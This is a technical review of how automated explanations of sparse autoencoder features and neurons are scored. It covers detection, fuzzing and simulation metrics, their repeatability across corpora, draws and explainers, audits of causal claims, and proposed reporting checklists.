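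Either the experts wrote worse explanations, or the tests didn't give better explanations higher scores. For example, one feature fires on "so far" and similar phrases. Delphi's explanation, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5% on detection. The experts' explanation also covered "thus far" and "to date", and scored 59%. Every text that fits Delphi's explanation also fits the experts', and few random texts contain the two extra phrases. If Haiku, the scorer, had applied both explanations correctly, their scores should have been similar, so the most likely cause of the gap is that it misapplied the longer one.

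In another case, the experts wrote that a feature "anticipates the next token being related to applications". This explanation scored 55% on detection, while Delphi's description of the inputs scored 85.5%. Detection tests only how well an explanation predicts when the feature fires, so it doesn't measure whether a claim about output is correct. Both explanations may be right, and someone who wanted to steer with this feature would probably prefer the experts' version.

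A third feature is harder to judge. The experts' explanation described grammatical words used in nonstandard ways. It scored 30.5% on detection and 26.5% on fuzzing, both well below chance, so it seems to have led the scorer towards the wrong texts. Parkhamchuk and Payne say the explanation was accurate when they tested it by hand, but hand-picked tests can easily miss the cases where an explanation fails.

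The embedding scores partly support the view that the tests are at fault. The embedding test compares meanings without asking a model to apply the explanation as a rule. The experts did almost as well as the automated methods on this test, so they had probably identified the right topics. In the earlier comparison by Paulo and colleagues, people's explanations also scored about as well as models' on detection and fuzzing. The experts' low scores are therefore not typical of human explanations, and may come from the detailed style of the explanations they wrote.

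The agent's behaviour also suggests that scores can rise without a better understanding of the feature. In one run it tried 45 rewordings of an explanation for a 2% gain, without investigating further. A simple script that tried several strategies and kept the highest-scoring explanation beat both Delphi and the agent.

This doesn't show that the experts' explanations were better. They were written to meet Parkhamchuk and Payne's own criteria, such as covering edge cases and effects on output, and the post reports no blind comparison by outside judges. A more decisive test would have other people use both sets of explanations to predict where the features fire. If people also predicted badly with the experts' explanations, the problem would lie in the explanations themselves.

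Parkhamchuk and Payne suggest that the quality of the SAE features limits how high any explanation can score. Such a limit might explain why nobody scored above 84% on average, but not why the experts scored 16 points lower, so the experts' results are poor evidence for it. The differences between features are more relevant. The best score from any source averaged 91.6% for features whose activations were concentrated on one token and 76.7% for those spread most widely over different tokens, though each group contains only five features.

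### Tracing a failure to its source

A low score could come from the SAE, the explainer or the scorer. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that helps experts identify the source. It collects explanations of each feature from Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and scores each explanation on fuzzing, detection and an embedding test. It also groups phrases with similar meanings and calculates how much the three explainers agree. If two explanations are "leaking liquids" and the third is "plumbing", the consensus score is 0.33. If all three are the same, it is 1.

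An expert then works through three stages:

- *Similar features*: the expert compares pairs of features to see whether the SAE has split one concept arbitrarily.
- *Explanations*: the expert reads each feature's activating examples and decides whether the explanations fit.
- *Cause of failure*: if they don't fit, the expert decides whether the explainers missed a spelling pattern, missed a shared context, or had no common pattern to find. The last case counts as a failure of the SAE.

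One expert found a feature that fires on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but apparently not on "state", which has its own feature. Each explanation looked accurate on its own, and the expert noticed the problem only when comparing them.

Three researchers each spent about two hours on an SAE with 16,384 features. Each assigned 138 to 168 labels by hand, and a classifier extended these to the remaining features. By this method, 45% to 51% of the features were well explained and 43% to 46% had no coherent pattern. Kim and colleagues conclude that most failures come from the SAE. But an expert who finds no pattern in 20 examples hasn't shown that none exists. The feature may also have a clear effect on the output, as seven of the 50 features in Parkhamchuk and Payne's review seemed to. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that such features may need a separate category.

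The percentages are also uncertain because nearly all the labels come from the classifier. To check them, one of the researchers labelled 233 features with help from Claude Opus 4.8. The comparison uses macro-F1, the average F1 over the five categories, so rare categories count as much as common ones. The experts' labels scored 0.60 to 0.65, while the classifier's scored 0.23 to 0.29. These 233 features were harder than usual, because the tool deliberately asks experts about ambiguous cases.

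Kim and colleagues also report that combining the three experts helped. Together they scored 0.62, compared with 0.37 to 0.41 for each alone. Most of this gain comes from how the test was built. It contains only features that at least one expert had labelled by hand, so the combined score uses no classifier labels, while each individual score includes many. The combined score is no better than the experts' individual scores on the features they labelled themselves.

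Human judgement helped most clearly in spotting features without a pattern. Rules based only on the automated scores recognised 10% of these and classed 58% as well explained. The experts' sessions, including the classifier's labels, recognised 67% to 87%, but they were stricter in general and also rejected more of the good explanations.

### Plausible explanations that are wrong

A model may write a wrong explanation because it fits the examples shown, and people can find it convincing for the same reason. Someone who reads "references to coffee" beside several texts about coffee has no reason to suspect that the feature might also respond to "coffin".

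The order in which people see the evidence may matter too. One of the three experts in the *DECODE* study read the explainers' shared phrases before the activating examples. When the phrase for one feature was "missing", the expert looked for that idea, found few matches and rejected the explanations, but accepted them after noticing paraphrases such as "citation omitted". The same expert reversed two other labels in this way, while the two who read the examples first made no such reversals. Kim and colleagues call this anchoring and recommend showing the examples first. Three reversals by one person are weak evidence, and in the case they describe, the expert at first rejected a good explanation rather than accepting a bad one.

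None of these studies gave people explanations known to be wrong and counted how many they accepted. Researchers could do this by mixing in explanations of similar features, or ones that are slightly too broad. Without such a control, a high approval rate could mean that the explanations are good or that the raters are easily satisfied. In the crowdsourced study and the intruder test, raters only say what is in an image or which text is different, and the researchers compare the answers with the activations. This avoids the problem because raters don't have to decide whether an explanation is right. Neither design tests what a component does to the model's output, which people can't judge from the inputs alone.

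## Evidence from repeating the pipeline

Some choices in a pipeline have nothing to do with the feature being explained, such as which ten excerpts are drawn from a larger pool. If a score reflects the feature and its explanation, it should stay about the same when researchers change one of these choices and run the pipeline again. A score that changes from run to run is weak evidence, but a stable score may still be wrong, since a pipeline can repeat the same mistake every time.

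### One neuron, several apparent meanings

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi and colleagues looked for patterns in the sentences that most activated individual neurons in the final layer of BERT, an early language model. In one dataset, the top sentences for neuron 221 suggested that it responded to song titles. In 58,645 sentences from a question-answering dataset based on Wikipedia, the top sentences had nothing to do with songs. A collection of books suggested a third meaning, so anyone who searched only one dataset would have found a convincing label without seeing that the other datasets suggested different ones.

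Other neurons also had more than one pattern. According to a survey, *Interpretability in Activation Space Analysis of Transformers* (2023), the neurons in the study averaged 2.5 distinct patterns across four datasets, whereas a neuron with a single clear meaning would have had one.

A mixed corpus gives some protection. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) studies neurons that promote a specific next token. Each set of top examples came from at least two of the datasets in the Pile, a large and varied corpus. The paper argues that this makes the illusion less likely, but acknowledges that a neuron might still activate most strongly in only one kind of text.

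### Two measures of repeatability

BERT's neurons may have been polysemantic, so SAE features might be expected to do better. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) tested this on SAEs for two subject models, the small Pythia-160M and the multilingual Apertus-8B. Gemini Flash explained each feature from up to ten strongly activating excerpts, then scored the explanation on simulation, detection, fuzzing and FADE's purity measure. The researchers changed one choice at a time:

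- *Corpus*: the Pile, the web corpus C4, Wikipedia or code from GitHub, with 10,000 excerpts of 32 tokens from each.
- *Draw*: five random selections of ten excerpts from the 100 that activate the feature most.
- *Explainer*: Gemini Flash or GPT-4o mini.
- *Paraphrase*: the original explanation or one of three rewordings.
- *Architecture*: a standard SAE, a BatchTopK SAE, which keeps a fixed average number of features active, or a Matryoshka SAE, which has smaller SAEs nested inside it.

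Their main measure is the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variance in scores that comes from stable differences between features:

ICC = B / (B + W)

B is the variance between features, and W is the variance in a single feature's score across repetitions. The paper counts an ICC of 0.75 or more as good and one below 0.5 as poor. In the invented example below, two metrics give the same scores in the first draw but not in the second.

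| Feature | First draw | Second draw, steady metric | Second draw, erratic metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Average | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| ICC over both draws | | 0.95 | −0.33 |

For the steady metric, B is 0.061 and W is 0.003, which gives an ICC of 0.95. For the erratic metric, W is 0.09. Averaging two scores halves the variance of the noise, so noise alone should give the three features' averages a variance of about 0.045. Their variance is only 0.0225, so the estimate of B is −0.0225 and the ICC is negative. A true share can't be negative, so a negative estimate means there is no sign of stable differences between features. The average score is 0.6 throughout, so it doesn't reveal the problem.

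The second measure, top-k overlap, is closer to how researchers use scores when they choose the best features for a figure or a steering experiment. It takes the k highest-scoring features from each of two runs and divides the number of features on both lists by the number on at least one. Suppose two runs score 200 features and their top-ten lists share five. The lists then contain 15 different features, so the overlap is 5/15, or 0.33. Two random lists would have an overlap of about 10/390, or 0.026, so the lift, the ratio of observed overlap to chance overlap, is 13.

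### Which choices change the scores

The table gives the ICC for Pythia, then for Apertus.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Draw | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Paraphrase | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

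Rewording an explanation hardly affects simulation or detection scores. On Pythia, the lift for detection corresponds to top-ten lists that share nine of their ten features. Gemini Flash both wrote and scored the paraphrases, which could have made the scores look too stable, but paraphrases by GPT-4o mini gave similar results for both metrics.

Van der Ben and colleagues describe detection as the most stable metric overall, although its ICC across draws is poor, probably because most features got nearly the same score. With ten activating texts, ten silent ones and yes-or-no answers, a detection score can change only in steps of 0.05. The standard deviation between features in each draw was also about 0.05, so a one-step change can reorder them. The scores are therefore too coarse to rank features, even though they don't fluctuate much. Ties may also explain why the two explainers' top-ten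 lists for detection on Pythia shared only one feature, despite an ICC of 0.75.

The paper calls fuzzing unreliable in every condition and advises against using it alone. But its average fuzzing scores were 0.51 to 0.57, where chance is 0.5, while the median in the work of Paulo and colleagues was 0.76. Scores this close to chance are largely noise, so they would be hard to repeat even if the method were sound. The result is good evidence against this implementation of fuzzing but weaker evidence against the method in general.

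### Differences between corpora

Some SAE features have the same problem as the BERT neurons. Given examples from the Pile, Gemini Flash described one Apertus feature as titles and headings. Given examples from other corpora, it described the same feature as the ends of phrases (C4), passive constructions with "by" (Wikipedia) and comments in assembly language (GitHub). For other features, the explanations from different corpora seem to describe different aspects of one meaning. The explanations of one Pythia feature mention bacteria and infection in the Pile, diseases in Wikipedia and computer viruses in code.

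A feature's explanation can change between corpora while its score stays stable. A third feature had simulation scores between 0.68 and 0.82 in all four corpora, but its explanations described headings, physical properties, attributed statements and assembly code. The pipeline scored each explanation on the corpus it came from, so four different explanations could all score well. Comparing them with an embedding model wouldn't have revealed the change clearly either, because their average similarity was 0.84, not far below the 0.95 typical of paraphrases on Apertus.

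Part of the disagreement between corpora must come from real differences in their text, since a feature for assembly code has little to respond to in Wikipedia. Van der Ben and colleagues argue that this can't be the whole explanation, because scores also disagree between the Pile and C4, which are both general text. However, they did not compare two separate samples of the Pile, which would have shown how much disagreement comes from sampling alone. Their samples were also small, at 320,000 tokens per corpus compared with Delphi's 10 million. Only 143 of the 258 Pythia features that fired in the Pile sample had ten activating excerpts, so the explainer often had fewer. Larger samples might well make the scores agree better.

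These results are compatible with Paulo and colleagues' finding that features got about equally good explanations from two different corpora. Paulo and colleagues compared typical scores over many features, and these hardly moved in the new study either. On Pythia, detection averaged 0.655 in the Pile, 0.673 in C4, 0.671 in Wikipedia and 0.688 in code. The corpora differ in which features score well, and comparing typical scores can't reveal that. Van der Ben and colleagues instead describe the earlier finding as being about the SAE's training data, but Paulo and colleagues had varied the corpus from which they collected activations.

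### What changed with each draw

Simulation scores were almost unrelated from one draw to the next. On Pythia, the top-ten lists from different draws overlapped 0.82 times as much as expected by chance, or about one shared feature for every three pairs of draws. Differences between the explanations probably didn't cause this. For example, all five explanations of one Pythia feature describe algebraic equations in nearly the same words, yet their simulation scores were 0.25, 0.73, 0.50, −0.01 and −0.18. Their detection scores were all 0.65.

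Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that the texts used for scoring caused these differences. Each draw must therefore have changed the test as well as the explanation. The paraphrase experiment scored every version on the same texts, and the ICC for simulation was 0.86 or higher. So the near-zero reliability across draws is mainly evidence that the test was too small or too sensitive to its texts. To find out how much the choice of examples affects an explanation, researchers would need to vary the examples and keep the test fixed.

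The average scores suggest that something else changed too.

| Draw | Simulation, Pythia | Simulation, Apertus | Purity, Pythia | Purity, Apertus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.206 | 0.151 | 0.554 | 0.559 |
| 2 | 0.273 | 0.205 | 0.623 | 0.610 |
| 3 | 0.522 | 0.459 | 0.485 | 0.460 |
| 4 | 0.081 | 0.085 | 0.394 | 0.398 |
| 5 | −0.124 | −0.128 | 0.302 | 0.283 |

The averages differ greatly between draws, and they rise and fall together in two unrelated models. If the pipeline had chosen excerpts independently for each feature, luck would largely have cancelled out over the 239 Pythia features and 159 Apertus features, so each draw must have had something in common across all features. For example, a fixed random seed may have picked the same ranks from every feature's top 100, or put the texts in the same order. All five Pythia averages for simulation are also below the 0.67 to 0.74 that the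 same SAE and explainer achieved on the Pile in the other experiments.

The paper's summary, that stable averages hide unstable rankings, is therefore right about detection but not about simulation across draws, where the averages are unstable too. Those shifts in the average lower the ICC, because the version used for draws treats a shift that affects all features equally as noise. A rough calculation from the published averages and standard deviations suggests that removing the shifts would raise the ICC for simulation to about 0.12 on Pythia and 0.04 on Apertus. Both values are still very poor, so the shifts alone don't explain the unstable rankings.

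The simulation test may also differ from the usual one. The paper describes a prediction for every token, but its published prompt calls for one number per text. A correlation over a small set of texts would be much noisier than one over all their tokens, so these results may not apply to simulation as OpenAI ran it.

### Pipeline choices compared with SAE architecture

The paper's main conclusion is that pipeline choices affect scores more than the SAE's architecture does. The table gives the percentage of the variance due to each source, first for Pythia and then for Apertus.

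| Source | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 38 / 39 | 60 / 46 | 48 / 29 | 24 / 23 |
| Draw | 50 / 47 | 20 / 17 | 11 / 8 | 63 / 62 |
| Explainer | 5 / 5 | 11 / 9 | 11 / 6 | 7 / 9 |
| Paraphrase | 4 / 5 | 8 / 13 | 29 / 57 | 7 / 5 |
| Architecture | 2 / 3 | 1 / 15 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 1 |

Some figures in the paper's main text differ from these, such as 59% instead of 50% for the effect of draws on simulation in Pythia, but architecture's share is small in both versions.

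The percentages add up to about 100 without any share for differences between features, so they seem to divide only the variance from these five sources. They also depend on which alternatives the researchers chose. Replacing Wikipedia with source code is a drastic change, while the three SAEs for each model had similar sizes and the same kind of training data. A study that compared two similar corpora and three very different SAEs could have reached the opposite conclusion.

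The paper describes all the differences between the Apertus SAEs in its architecture experiment as small, but the BatchTopK SAE averaged 0.700 on detection, while the other two averaged 0.619 and 0.618. Assuming groups of equal size, that gap is about 0.7 standard deviations, which is between medium and large on the paper's scale. Architecture may not be the cause, though. The same BatchTopK SAE averaged about 0.70 in the corpus and paraphrase experiments but 0.60 to 0.62 in the draw and explainer experiments, with the same corpus and main explainer. The way each experiment selected its features may have caused this difference. Since one team's scores for one SAE can differ by about 0.1 between experiments, readers have good reason to distrust a gap of that size between two papers.

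Van der Ben and colleagues don't claim that their results generalize. They studied one layer per model, with 100 to 267 features per condition, and used Gemini Flash as the only scorer. They recommend rerunning a pipeline on several draws before interpreting its scores. Their data support this recommendation even if the exact percentages differ in other settings.

### Averages over many features

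Papers that compare SAEs report an average over many features, which can be repeatable even when the individual scores are not. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited six of the tests in SAEBench, including its automated interpretability score. Over five runs on one SAE for Gemma 2 2B, each with a new random choice of 1,000 features, the score had a mean of 0.839 and a standard deviation of 0.004. If feature scores vary independently, a standard deviation of 0.13 for one feature is enough to produce 0.004 for the average of 1,000, so the result is compatible with a lot of noise in individual scores.

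Chanin uses the standard deviation s to work out how large a difference between two SAEs must be before it is unlikely to be noise. The difference between two scores has a standard deviation of √2 · s. Because s comes from only five runs, the 95% threshold is 2.78 times this value:

2.78 · √2 · s ≈ 3.93s ≈ 0.016

If a paper reports a score of 0.85 for its new SAE and 0.84 for an older one, each from a single run, it hasn't shown an improvement.

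Chanin next tested whether the score can distinguish between architectures. The test used four SAEs, two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka, with either 50 or 100 features active per token, and scored them repeatedly during training. For each metric, Chanin divided the spread between the four SAEs' averages by the typical fluctuation from one checkpoint to the next. This ratio was 1.8 for automated interpretability, compared with 14.2 for reconstruction error and at least 5.4 for the best test of concept detection.

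At a ratio of 1.8, comparing one checkpoint from each of two SAEs would rank them correctly about 84% of the time, if the differences and the fluctuations both follow a normal distribution. Chanin's statement that choosing a winner from one checkpoint at such low ratios is "roughly a coin flip" is therefore too pessimistic for this ratio. The 84% estimate leaves out the variation between training runs, because Chanin trained each of the four SAEs only once.

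A second set of SAEs does include that variation, with four versions of the Matryoshka design that differ in one setting, each trained three times. The setting accounted for only 16% of the variance in the automated interpretability score, the training run for 11%, and fluctuations between checkpoints for 72%. In simulations of pure noise, the setting's share exceeded 10% about one time in 50, so there is some evidence that the score responds to the setting. But the same version didn't score highest in all three training runs. The score can therefore separate clearly different SAEs fairly often, but it is unreliable for judging the small design changes that many papers test.

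Chanin also scored two damaged SAEs, using 200 features per run. Shuffling the decoder directions among the features left the score at 0.790, because the test never uses those directions. An SAE with random weights and the same number of active features scored 0.694, close to the 0.71 that a judge would get by rejecting every text. Chanin checked some other metrics against known correct features in synthetic data, but could not check this score that way because the data contain no text to explain.

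The audit still recommends reporting the automated interpretability score by default, and advises against two other SAEBench metrics. It also compared how different metrics rank the same SAEs, and found an average rank correlation of 0.44 for the four clearly different SAEs but 0.08 for the similar Matryoshka versions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, attributes this disagreement partly to the scores rewarding different things, so averaging more runs would reduce the noise but not make the metrics agree.

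## What published papers report

Rerunning a pipeline can change its scores, so readers can't judge a paper's explanations without knowing which texts, models and tests it used. Published papers vary widely in how much of this they report. The survey by Feldhus and Kopf gives the broadest overview and covers work up to 2025. A small 2026 audit examines how papers justify causal claims, and several other 2026 papers show what researchers report when explanations are only one of their tools.

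### Explainers, texts and tests up to 2025

One of the survey's tables lists 16 studies with the source of their descriptions, the models they describe and the dataset they used. Language models wrote the descriptions in 14 of the studies, and people wrote them in the other two, both about circuits. Ten of the 14 used an OpenAI model. Only two used a model with open weights, and both chose Llama 3.1 70B. The other 12 used only commercial models, which may no longer be available to anyone repeating the work. The table lists one model only as "Gemini Flash", a name that covers several versions, although the study itself may be more specific.

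The subject models in this table were small, the largest being Gemma 2 9B. Nine studies used general text collections such as web pages, with seven different collections or combinations among them. Six used specialised texts, such as physics papers or short biographies, and the table lists the last study's dataset as "unspecified". Features can rank differently from one corpus to another, so scores from these studies are hard to compare even where the metric is the same.

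A second table in the survey sorts 19 studies by how they evaluated their descriptions. A study can appear under several kinds of test.

| Kind of test | Studies |
|---|---|
| A scorer makes predictions from the description | 11 |
| People judge the description or the component | 7 |
| Activations on texts that fit the description, compared with other texts | 6 |
| Similarity in meaning to a reference or to other descriptions | 4 |
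| Effect on the model's output | 3 |

Seven of the 19 studies appear only under simulation correlation. Ten have neither a human evaluation nor a test of the output, and only one, by Gur-Arieh and colleagues, has both. In four of the seven human evaluations, people judged whether a description was right or plausible. In the other three, they judged readability or how many meanings a component has.

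These counts come only from the survey's two tables, which leave out some tests. OpenAI's 2023 work also scored explanations by how well the predicted activations preserved the model's output, and Templeton and colleagues steered features, but neither study appears under output-based tests. With both included, the count for output-based tests would be five of 19.

Feldhus and Kopf write that evaluations combining several perspectives are becoming the new standard, and cite two studies from 2025 that test both inputs and outputs. Their table lists nine studies from 2025, and the other seven do not test outputs, so this was more a hope than a description of practice. They say human evaluations are scarce because labelling polysemantic components is costly and ambiguous, and because the field usually writes explanations for experts who want to debug a model.

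### An audit of causal claims

Some papers also claim that a component causes a behaviour. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, examined how papers on the inner workings of models support such claims. They looked for identification assumptions, the conditions under which an experimental result would establish the causal claim.

For example, if amplifying a feature makes a model write about coffee, the experiment shows that the feature's direction can produce text about coffee. To conclude that the feature is the model's own unit for coffee, researchers must also assume that the SAE has found the model's real units, rather than just one of many ways to divide up its activations. This assumption is open to doubt. Lin and Liu cite a 2025 study by Leask and colleagues in which about a third of the features in a larger SAE were absent from a smaller one trained on the same data.

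Lin and Liu deliberately picked ten papers from several lines of research, including work by Bricken and colleagues, Templeton and colleagues, and Huang and colleagues. One person coded all ten. None had a dedicated section on identification assumptions, though six discussed them in part. The coder judged that none had a full test that could refute an assumption and that three had a partial one.

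The coder also checked for what Lin and Liu call validation-metric substitution, which means citing a good score, such as one for how well a feature fits a single concept, as support for a causal claim without stating the assumptions that would connect the two. Five papers did this and three did it in part. The remaining two were about ways such metrics fail.

The audit describes some papers inaccurately. It places the features studied by Bricken and colleagues in GPT-2, but they came from a one-layer model. It also reports that Huang and colleagues ablated single neurons, but they swapped activations between prompts, mostly for groups of neurons. These mistakes don't affect the audit's findings on whether a paper has a section on assumptions, but they make its more subjective judgements less trustworthy.

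Lin and Liu then extended the audit to 30 papers, which two people coded independently. Neither coder found a dedicated section in any of them. However, both read only abstracts and basic details such as the venue and year, and an abstract can't show whether the main text has such a section. The finding therefore rests almost entirely on the original ten papers.

The coders often disagreed. The table gives their raw agreement and Cohen's kappa, where 0 again means chance.

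| Question | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| What kind of causal claim does the abstract make? | 80% | 0.56 |
| Does the paper state its assumptions? | 57% | 0.26 |
| Does it include a test that could refute them? | 77% | 0.52 |
| Does a validation metric stand in for causal support? | 77% | 0.43 |

Validation-metric substitution appeared in 19 papers when disagreements between coders counted in a paper's favour, and in 26 when disagreements counted against it. Even the 19 included all six papers on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), but only two of the seven on activation patching, which swaps activations between prompts. Another coder's answers agreed only weakly with the coding that gave the count of 19 (kappa 0.25), and hardly better than chance on whether papers stated their assumptions (kappa 0.08).

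Lin and Liu argue that this disagreement strengthens their case for a disclosure norm, because clearly stated assumptions would be easy to code. It could equally mean that the categories are vague or that abstracts contain too little information to judge. The audit is reasonable evidence that substitution is common in well-known papers, but Lin and Liu acknowledge that it can't estimate prevalence and say that their argument doesn't depend on it.

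### Explanations as one tool among others

Like *Learning from the Right Rollouts* and *Sparse Transformer*, three further papers from 2026 use automated explanations but mainly study something else. Naghashyar, Batra and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning*, look for features that represent spatial relations, such as "above", in a language model trained to process images. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* presents a classifier that detects AI-written text from SAE features and uses the features' labels to explain its decisions. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, study a problem in SAE training and use explanation scores to test a fix.

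| | Naghashyar and colleagues | *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* | Delisle and Tan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples for the explainer | up to 5, all among the strongest | 10, from several activation levels and inactive documents | up to 30: ten of the strongest and five from each quarter of the activation range |
| Activating test texts | held-out samples | part of a set of 50 documents from all levels | up to 50, from separate articles |
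| Silent test texts | random questions about images | inactive documents in the same set | 50 random, and up to 50 that activate a similar feature |
| Explainer | gpt-4o-mini | gemini-3.1-flash-lite | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct or Mistral-Small-24B-Instruct-2501 |
| Scorer | same model | same model | the other model |
| Choice of features | filtered for spatial questions, then lightly reviewed by hand | all features at four layers, then filtered by score | the 100 with the largest effect and 100 random ones per SAE |
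| Score | F1 | rank correlation | AUC |
| Uncertainty | one score per feature | one score per feature | 95% intervals for differences in the average |

The three papers covered here are too few to represent the field. They report the most detail where explanation scores support a conclusion, and less where the labels mainly introduce features that the researchers then study in other ways. All three name their models, and the model that writes a label often scores it too.

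### An F1 score without sample sizes

The appendix by Naghashyar and colleagues includes both prompts and describes the test as two short rounds, but doesn't give the number of test samples. The paper's three worked examples have F1 scores of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.7. A score of 0.8 could come from five activating and five silent samples, with one miss and one false alarm. The same score from several hundred samples would be much stronger evidence. The proportion of activating samples also matters, because if it is one half, a scorer that accepts everything gets an F1 of 0.67, which is only slightly below 0.7.

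Adding heat maps of the model's attention to the images raised F1 by about 0.2 in early results. The explainer and scorer models both received the heat maps, so the gain could have come from better labels, an easier test or both.

The researchers also tested the paper's main claim by removing features and measuring the effect, so the claim doesn't depend on these scores. For 11 features, accuracy on questions about the relevant spatial relation fell by 6 to 16 percentage points, while accuracy on general questions about images fell by less than one point. The paper presents these as its top features, ranked in the main text by the size of the drop. The figures therefore probably overstate the effect of a typical spatial feature, but they are still better evidence of what the features do than any F1 score.

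A later paper from the same group shows why the description of a test matters as much as its result. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues, 2026) applies the approach to three families of models and again labels features by automated interpretation. For the model that both papers cover, it lists ten features that also appear in the earlier paper's appendix, with results that match to two decimal places.

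The two papers describe the control experiment differently. The earlier paper describes removing random features from the same layer, which tests whether removing any direction would do similar damage. The later one describes removing the same feature and asking about relations that aren't spatial, which tests whether the damage is limited to spatial questions. The earlier paper also describes removal from one layer, while the later one describes removal from every layer. Both report the same numbers, so at least one seems to describe the procedure incorrectly.

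### A cut-off for trustworthy labels

*Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* uses explanation scores to select which features the classifier may use. Given a feature's label, the scorer predicts the feature's activation level on each of 50 documents, and the score is the rank correlation between the predicted and true levels. The main results use only features that score above 0.7.

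A correlation of 0.7 from 50 documents has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.5 to 0.8. The researchers scored more than 65,000 features for each set of SAEs, so some must have passed the cut-off by luck. The test can also fail to detect that a label is too broad. In an example from the paper, a feature fires on "Tom" only after "Hello". If "Tom" appears in the corpus only after "Hello", the label "Tom" gets a perfect score.

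The researchers checked for this problem informally. They had language models turn some of the labels into search patterns, then compared the matches with the features' activations. About half of these labels were almost perfect. The rest fitted the texts that activate the feature but also, to varying degrees, texts that don't, so for those features the exclusivity claim held better than the input claim.

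The researchers also tested whether the labels are useful in practice. They took 1,000 documents from each of two datasets, half of them written by people and half by AI. For each active feature that contributed to the classifier's decision, they had Gemini rewrite the document to remove only what the feature's label described. If the labels are accurate, removing an important feature this way should change the classifier's output more than removing an unimportant one.

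The rank correlation between a feature's importance and the effect of the rewriting was 0.69 to 0.81 on academic peer reviews and 0.36 to 0.62 on more varied texts. It was higher with the cut-off than without it in all six comparisons, which suggests that the score helps to select usable labels. However, the cut-off also changes which features the classifier uses, which may explain part of the difference. Gemini also wrote the labels, so it may have interpreted them better than a person would.

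### Two models that test each other's labels

Delisle and Tan report enough detail to show how much a result depends on the test. In many language models, a few extremely large activations make one direction account for most of the variance. SAEs then use features to reconstruct that direction. These features seem very important when ablated, but most do not reappear in another training run. The fix is to remove the direction before training the SAE and add it back to the reconstruction afterwards.

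They tested whether the repair makes important features easier to explain by having Qwen write labels and Mistral score them, then swapping the roles. The score is the AUC for distinguishing texts that activate a feature from texts that don't, where 0.5 is chance. The table gives average scores for the 100 most important features, before and after the repair, in two of the eight subject models.

| Subject model | Explainer | Random silent texts | Texts that activate a similar feature |
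|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Qwen | 0.470 → 0.727 | 0.411 → 0.633 |
| GPT-2 | Mistral | 0.665 → 0.715 | 0.629 → 0.619 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Qwen | 0.521 → 0.722 | 0.509 → 0.629 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Mistral | 0.586 → 0.699 | 0.625 → 0.621 |

In GPT-2, the improvement on random texts is 0.257 (95% confidence interval 0.196 to 0.313) with Qwen as the explainer and 0.049 (0.008 to 0.092) with Mistral. A paper that tested only one pair of models could have reported either a large improvement or a marginal one, with a confidence interval that excluded the other result.

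The conclusion also depends on the choice of silent texts. With random silent texts, the repair helped in five of the eight subject models, whichever model wrote the labels. With harder silent texts, which activate a similar feature, it still helped in all five when Qwen wrote the labels. When Mistral wrote the labels, the gain disappeared in two of the five, shrank in two and persisted in one. The results for random texts are in the paper's main text, and the others are in the appendix.

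Scores also depended on which features were tested. In GPT-2 before the repair, Qwen's labels averaged 0.470 for the most important features and 0.753 for random ones. Someone who tested only random features would have concluded that the SAE was fairly easy to explain, although the most important features, which a researcher would probably study first, scored no better than chance.

The confidence intervals don't include variation between training runs, because they come from resampling the features and each SAE in this test was trained only once. Delisle and Tan found that in GPT-2 about 47 of the 50 most important features had no match in another training run. A second run of the unrepaired SAE would therefore have produced mostly different features to test.

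## What a paper should report for each kind of claim

Several groups have proposed what a paper should report about its explanations. Some proposals cover scores and others cover the wording of causal claims, but none covers every way papers use explanations.

### Rules for reporting scores

The Minimum Reporting Checklist by van der Ben and colleagues has five fields.

| Field | What the paper should state |
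|---|---|
| Corpus | name, size and kind of text |
| Sampling | number of activating examples and how the pipeline chose them, such as the top 10 from a pool of 100 |
| Draws | number of independent draws; a paper with only one should call this a limitation |
| Explainer | model name and version |
| Stability | the intraclass correlation (ICC), the top-k lift, or both |

The checklist is short enough for any paper to follow, but it leaves out the scorer, the prompts and the texts on which the feature does not activate. Two papers could therefore give identical answers in all five fields and still report scores that can't be compared. Version numbers are also easy to forget. The paper that proposes the checklist refers to its own explainer and scorer in the main text as "Gemini Flash", without a version.

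The same paper proposes a Stability Check. Researchers repeat the evaluation several times and vary one factor, by default the random draw, because new draws are easy to make and often change the scores most. The metric passes if the ICC is at least 0.5 and the top-k lists overlap at least twice as much as expected by chance. Van der Ben and colleagues advise against comparing papers on a metric that fails, unless the papers use a standardised pipeline. They describe passing as a minimum condition that doesn't guarantee the score is valid.

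These thresholds are low. At an ICC of 0.5, half of the variance in the scores is noise. The overlap threshold is even weaker. Suppose two draws score 200 features and their top-ten lists share only one. The two lists contain 19 different features, so the overlap is 1/19, or 0.053. Chance predicts about 0.026, so the lift is 2.05 and the metric passes, although nine of the ten features changed. A paper that picks features by score should also report how many of them reappear in the next draw.

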